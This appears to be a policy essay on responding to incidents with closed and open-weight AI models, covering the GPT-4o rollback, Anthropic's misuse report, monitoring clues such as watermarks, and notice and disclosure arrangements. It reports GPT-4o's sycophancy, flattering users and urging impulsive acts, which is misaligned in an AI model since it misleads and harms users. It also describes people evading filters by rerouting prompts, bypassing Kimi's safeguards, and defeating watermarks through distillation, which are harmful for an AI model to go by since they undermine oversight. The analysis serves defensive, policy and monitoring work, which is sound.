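| Contain | Developer suspends accounts, tightens filters or brings back an earlier version | Developer asks hubs and hosts to stop offering the file. Nobody can reach private copies. | Application developer switches off a tool or the whole assistant, and cancels stolen keys |
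| Correct | Developer replaces the model for everyone | Developer publishes new weights, which users may ignore | Application developer changes its prompt, permissions or model, but can't repair a closed model itself |
| Notify | Developer contacts its customers, but may not know who uses their products | Developer posts a notice, but doesn't know who holds copies | Application developer contacts its users and suppliers |
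| Learn | Developer tests the next version for the same fault | The same, and reconsiders whether to publish the next model | Application developer repeats the test whenever its model or tools change |

### Taking back an update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After widespread complaints (VentureBeat, 2025), the company began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April. By the next day, it had finished the rollback for free users and expected to finish it for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder (2025).

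OpenAI could roll the model back because it controlled the model that ChatGPT ran and still had a working earlier version. Users did not have to install anything. Correcting the training process took longer. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings, and it was still making changes after the rollback. The rollback also could not undo the effects of any bad advice people had already followed.

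OpenAI could not have rolled back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as it did GPT-4o. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked Hugging Face to remove the old one, but existing copies would have stayed in use. At the rate of 3 million downloads a month given in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people and automated software would have downloaded the model about 300,000 times in the three days before the GPT-4o rollback began.

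The same permanence can protect users, since a hospital running its own copy of a model would not receive an update like GPT-4o's unless it chose to install it.

### What Anthropic's monitoring found

Misuse can be harder to confirm than a fault, because the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

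The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research. The application pointed to a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks carrying the traffic, and told government authorities and other affected AI laboratories.

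The operator was back within days, and the platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to other, more permissive models. Neither a filter's block rate nor the number of banned accounts captures this displacement. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. A single reseller may create thousands of fake accounts, so this increase doesn't mean abuse grew eightfold.

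In another case, the filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In two others, which involved venoms and toxins, the filter let most of the work through because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

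Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly because the people involved are working scientists who may have meant no harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two outside experts, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Weber called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", though Anthropic itself said it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate.

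Reviewing a report is also a much weaker check than examining the logs behind it. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for identity checks and data retention, which it already requires for some models, so it has an interest in how people interpret the cases. It could let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the logs and publish a judgement without naming anyone. For now, the disclosure is good evidence that scientists are evading Anthropic's access rules to do research with dangerous potential, but weak evidence that any of them was building a weapon.

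The same report describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play characters that the apps presented as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the deception. The studio had also designed its apps to evade Apple's and Google's store reviews. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave details to both companies. Anthropic could cut off the characters and the stores could remove the apps, but the studio was best placed to tell users they had been talking to a machine and had a strong incentive not to.

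### What anyone can learn about published weights

Monitoring is difficult even for companies that run their own systems. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-4, describes the problems. It draws on a literature review and three workshops that CAISI, part of NIST, held in 2025. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. GPT-4o's flattery probably belongs under human factors, and a company that checked only whether its service was running would have missed it.

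According to the consultancy iason, one difficulty in the report is that logs are scattered across distributed systems. The bookshop has this problem because the shop, the broker and the host each hold part of the record. The six categories are useful as a checklist, but there is no settled method behind them, and practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor.

With open weights, the developer has no logs from private copies and has to rely on indirect clues.

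| Clue | What it can show | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Rough interest in a file on one hub | Repeat downloads, copies from elsewhere, and hosts that download once and serve many people |
| Ancestry inference | Which base model a derivative probably came from | Merging, training a different kind of model on the original's answers, deliberate disguise |
| Watermark in the weights | That a file is a copy of a marked model | Distillation, or several kinds of tampering together |
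| Watermark in the output | That a marked model probably produced a text or image | Switching off the software that adds the mark, or altering a model trained to produce it |
| Reports from hosts | Misuse on those hosts' services | Private copies, and hosts that don't keep logs |

Ancestry inference works because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model. A statistical test can compare two models with little compute, but checking a whole hub is harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the ancestry of the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and new models arrive every day. If a hub compared one withdrawn model with two million others and the test wrongly matched 0.1% of them (an invented rate), the hub would get about 2,000 false matches. A match therefore justifies investigating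 a model, but not deleting it automatically.

A developer can watermark a model's weights by making a hidden pattern of small changes to them or by training the model to give an unusual response. Some of these watermarks have withstood removal attempts well, but distillation can still defeat them. Watermarks in the output are more fragile, and compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting some of the weights) can each make them undetectable. No standard benchmark tests watermarks against realistic combinations of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. The detection rate for an unaltered copy is therefore a poor guide to the rate for an altered one.

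Abuse of closed models can also provide clues about what people may be doing with comparable downloaded ones, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's report shows the value and limits of this approach. One user in China, who was building military targeting software with Claude, had also connected it to a model on a private network. Anthropic could see that the second model existed, but would normally not be able to see what work it did.

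### Getting a fix to derivatives and applications

When a developer corrects a closed model, applications that use the latest version get the fix automatically. If the developer lets customers stay on an older version, those who do get the fix only when they switch or when the developer retires that version. With open weights, anyone who has modified the model has to redo their changes on the corrected file before their customers get the fix.

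Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of modifiers adopt each fix, and that each takes it from the model theirs was directly built on. The fix then reaches 0.6^*h* of derivatives *h* steps from the original, or 60% at one step, 36% at two and 22% at three. A modifier further down could start again from the corrected original, but would have to redo every change made in between.

Adopting the new version is voluntary because the developer has no access to existing copies, and many modifiers have no contract with it beyond a licence. Someone running a working product may reasonably hesitate to switch, since the new version could introduce other faults. A host, however, can replace the model for all its customers at once.

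Software vulnerability notices are a useful comparison. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, a public notice usually gives the flaw a number from a shared list called CVE, names the affected versions and points to a repaired one. A company can then use a scanner to check the notice against a list of the software it runs. Many companies are still slow to install repairs, but they can find out that they need them.

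A similar notice for a model would have to specify the exact file, the fault and whether derivatives are likely to inherit it. The bookshop could use the notice only if it knew which base model its own version came from, and many modifiers keep poor records. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that would let a modifier show it had applied a particular safety fix, but producing them for large training runs currently takes too much computation to be practical.

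Notices help much more with accidents than with misuse. The bookshop wants a repaired model, but someone who uses the fault to get harmful answers will keep the old file. More people could learn to exploit the fault from a detailed notice, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It would be better for the developer to tell the largest hosts first, give them a few days to add a filter, and then publish enough for other users to recognise whether the fault affects them.

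### Who hears about an incident

Developers already share some information about misuse. Anthropic gave other laboratories, authorities and app stores details of the cases relevant to them. In 2025, leading American developers agreed through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Laws in the EU and some US states also require certain developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

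These arrangements mainly connect large developers with one another and with governments. Small hosts, hubs, modifiers and companies that run private copies often hold the evidence about an open-weight model, and they may have no duty to report it or obvious place to send it. The Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models were not part of the 2025 agreement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists data sharing among the gaps that NIST's researchers found.

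Reports of weaknesses in a model sometimes go unanswered. The security company Mindgard told Moonshot that it had bypassed the safeguards on the open-weight model Kimi 2.6, but had received no reply when CBS News published its story. Moonshot couldn't have recalled the model, but it could have warned hosts and tested its next release for the same weakness.

Wider sharing could also harm innocent people. If Anthropic had circulated the names of the scientists in its report, every AI lab might have banned people whose work was legitimate. Companies could share patterns of abuse and details of fake-account networks widely, but give names only to authorities that can investigate. Anyone banned by several companies on the same evidence should be able to appeal all the bans in one place.

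### What to arrange before release

A developer can write a new filter after an incident, but it can't go back and collect the addresses of people who have already downloaded a model. Several arrangements have to be in place before the weights come out:

- Contacts. The developer should publish an address for reports, name the people who will answer it and have direct contacts at the main hubs and hosts. An application developer needs the same for its model and tool suppliers.
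- Version records. The developer should publish a hash for every file, and keep the files, training settings and test results. For a closed model, it also needs an earlier version that it can put back into service quickly.
- Notice channels. Downloaders should be able to subscribe to warnings in a format that software can read. Gated downloads give the developer a fuller list, though they put off some users.
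- Identifying marks. A watermark can reach every copy only if the developer adds it before publication.
- Protection for testers. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith safety researchers. Without that promise, someone who finds a fault may decide not to report it.
- Support for defenders. Maintainers of important software, hospitals and other likely targets need early access, technical help and money for repairs. The developer can still pay for this after release, but it can't give them back the head start.

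The developer can test most of this with a drill in the week before release. It could send its main hosts a notice about an invented fault, marked as an exercise, and measure how long each takes to find and replace the affected file. If half of them don't reply, it should delay the release until it has contacts who do.
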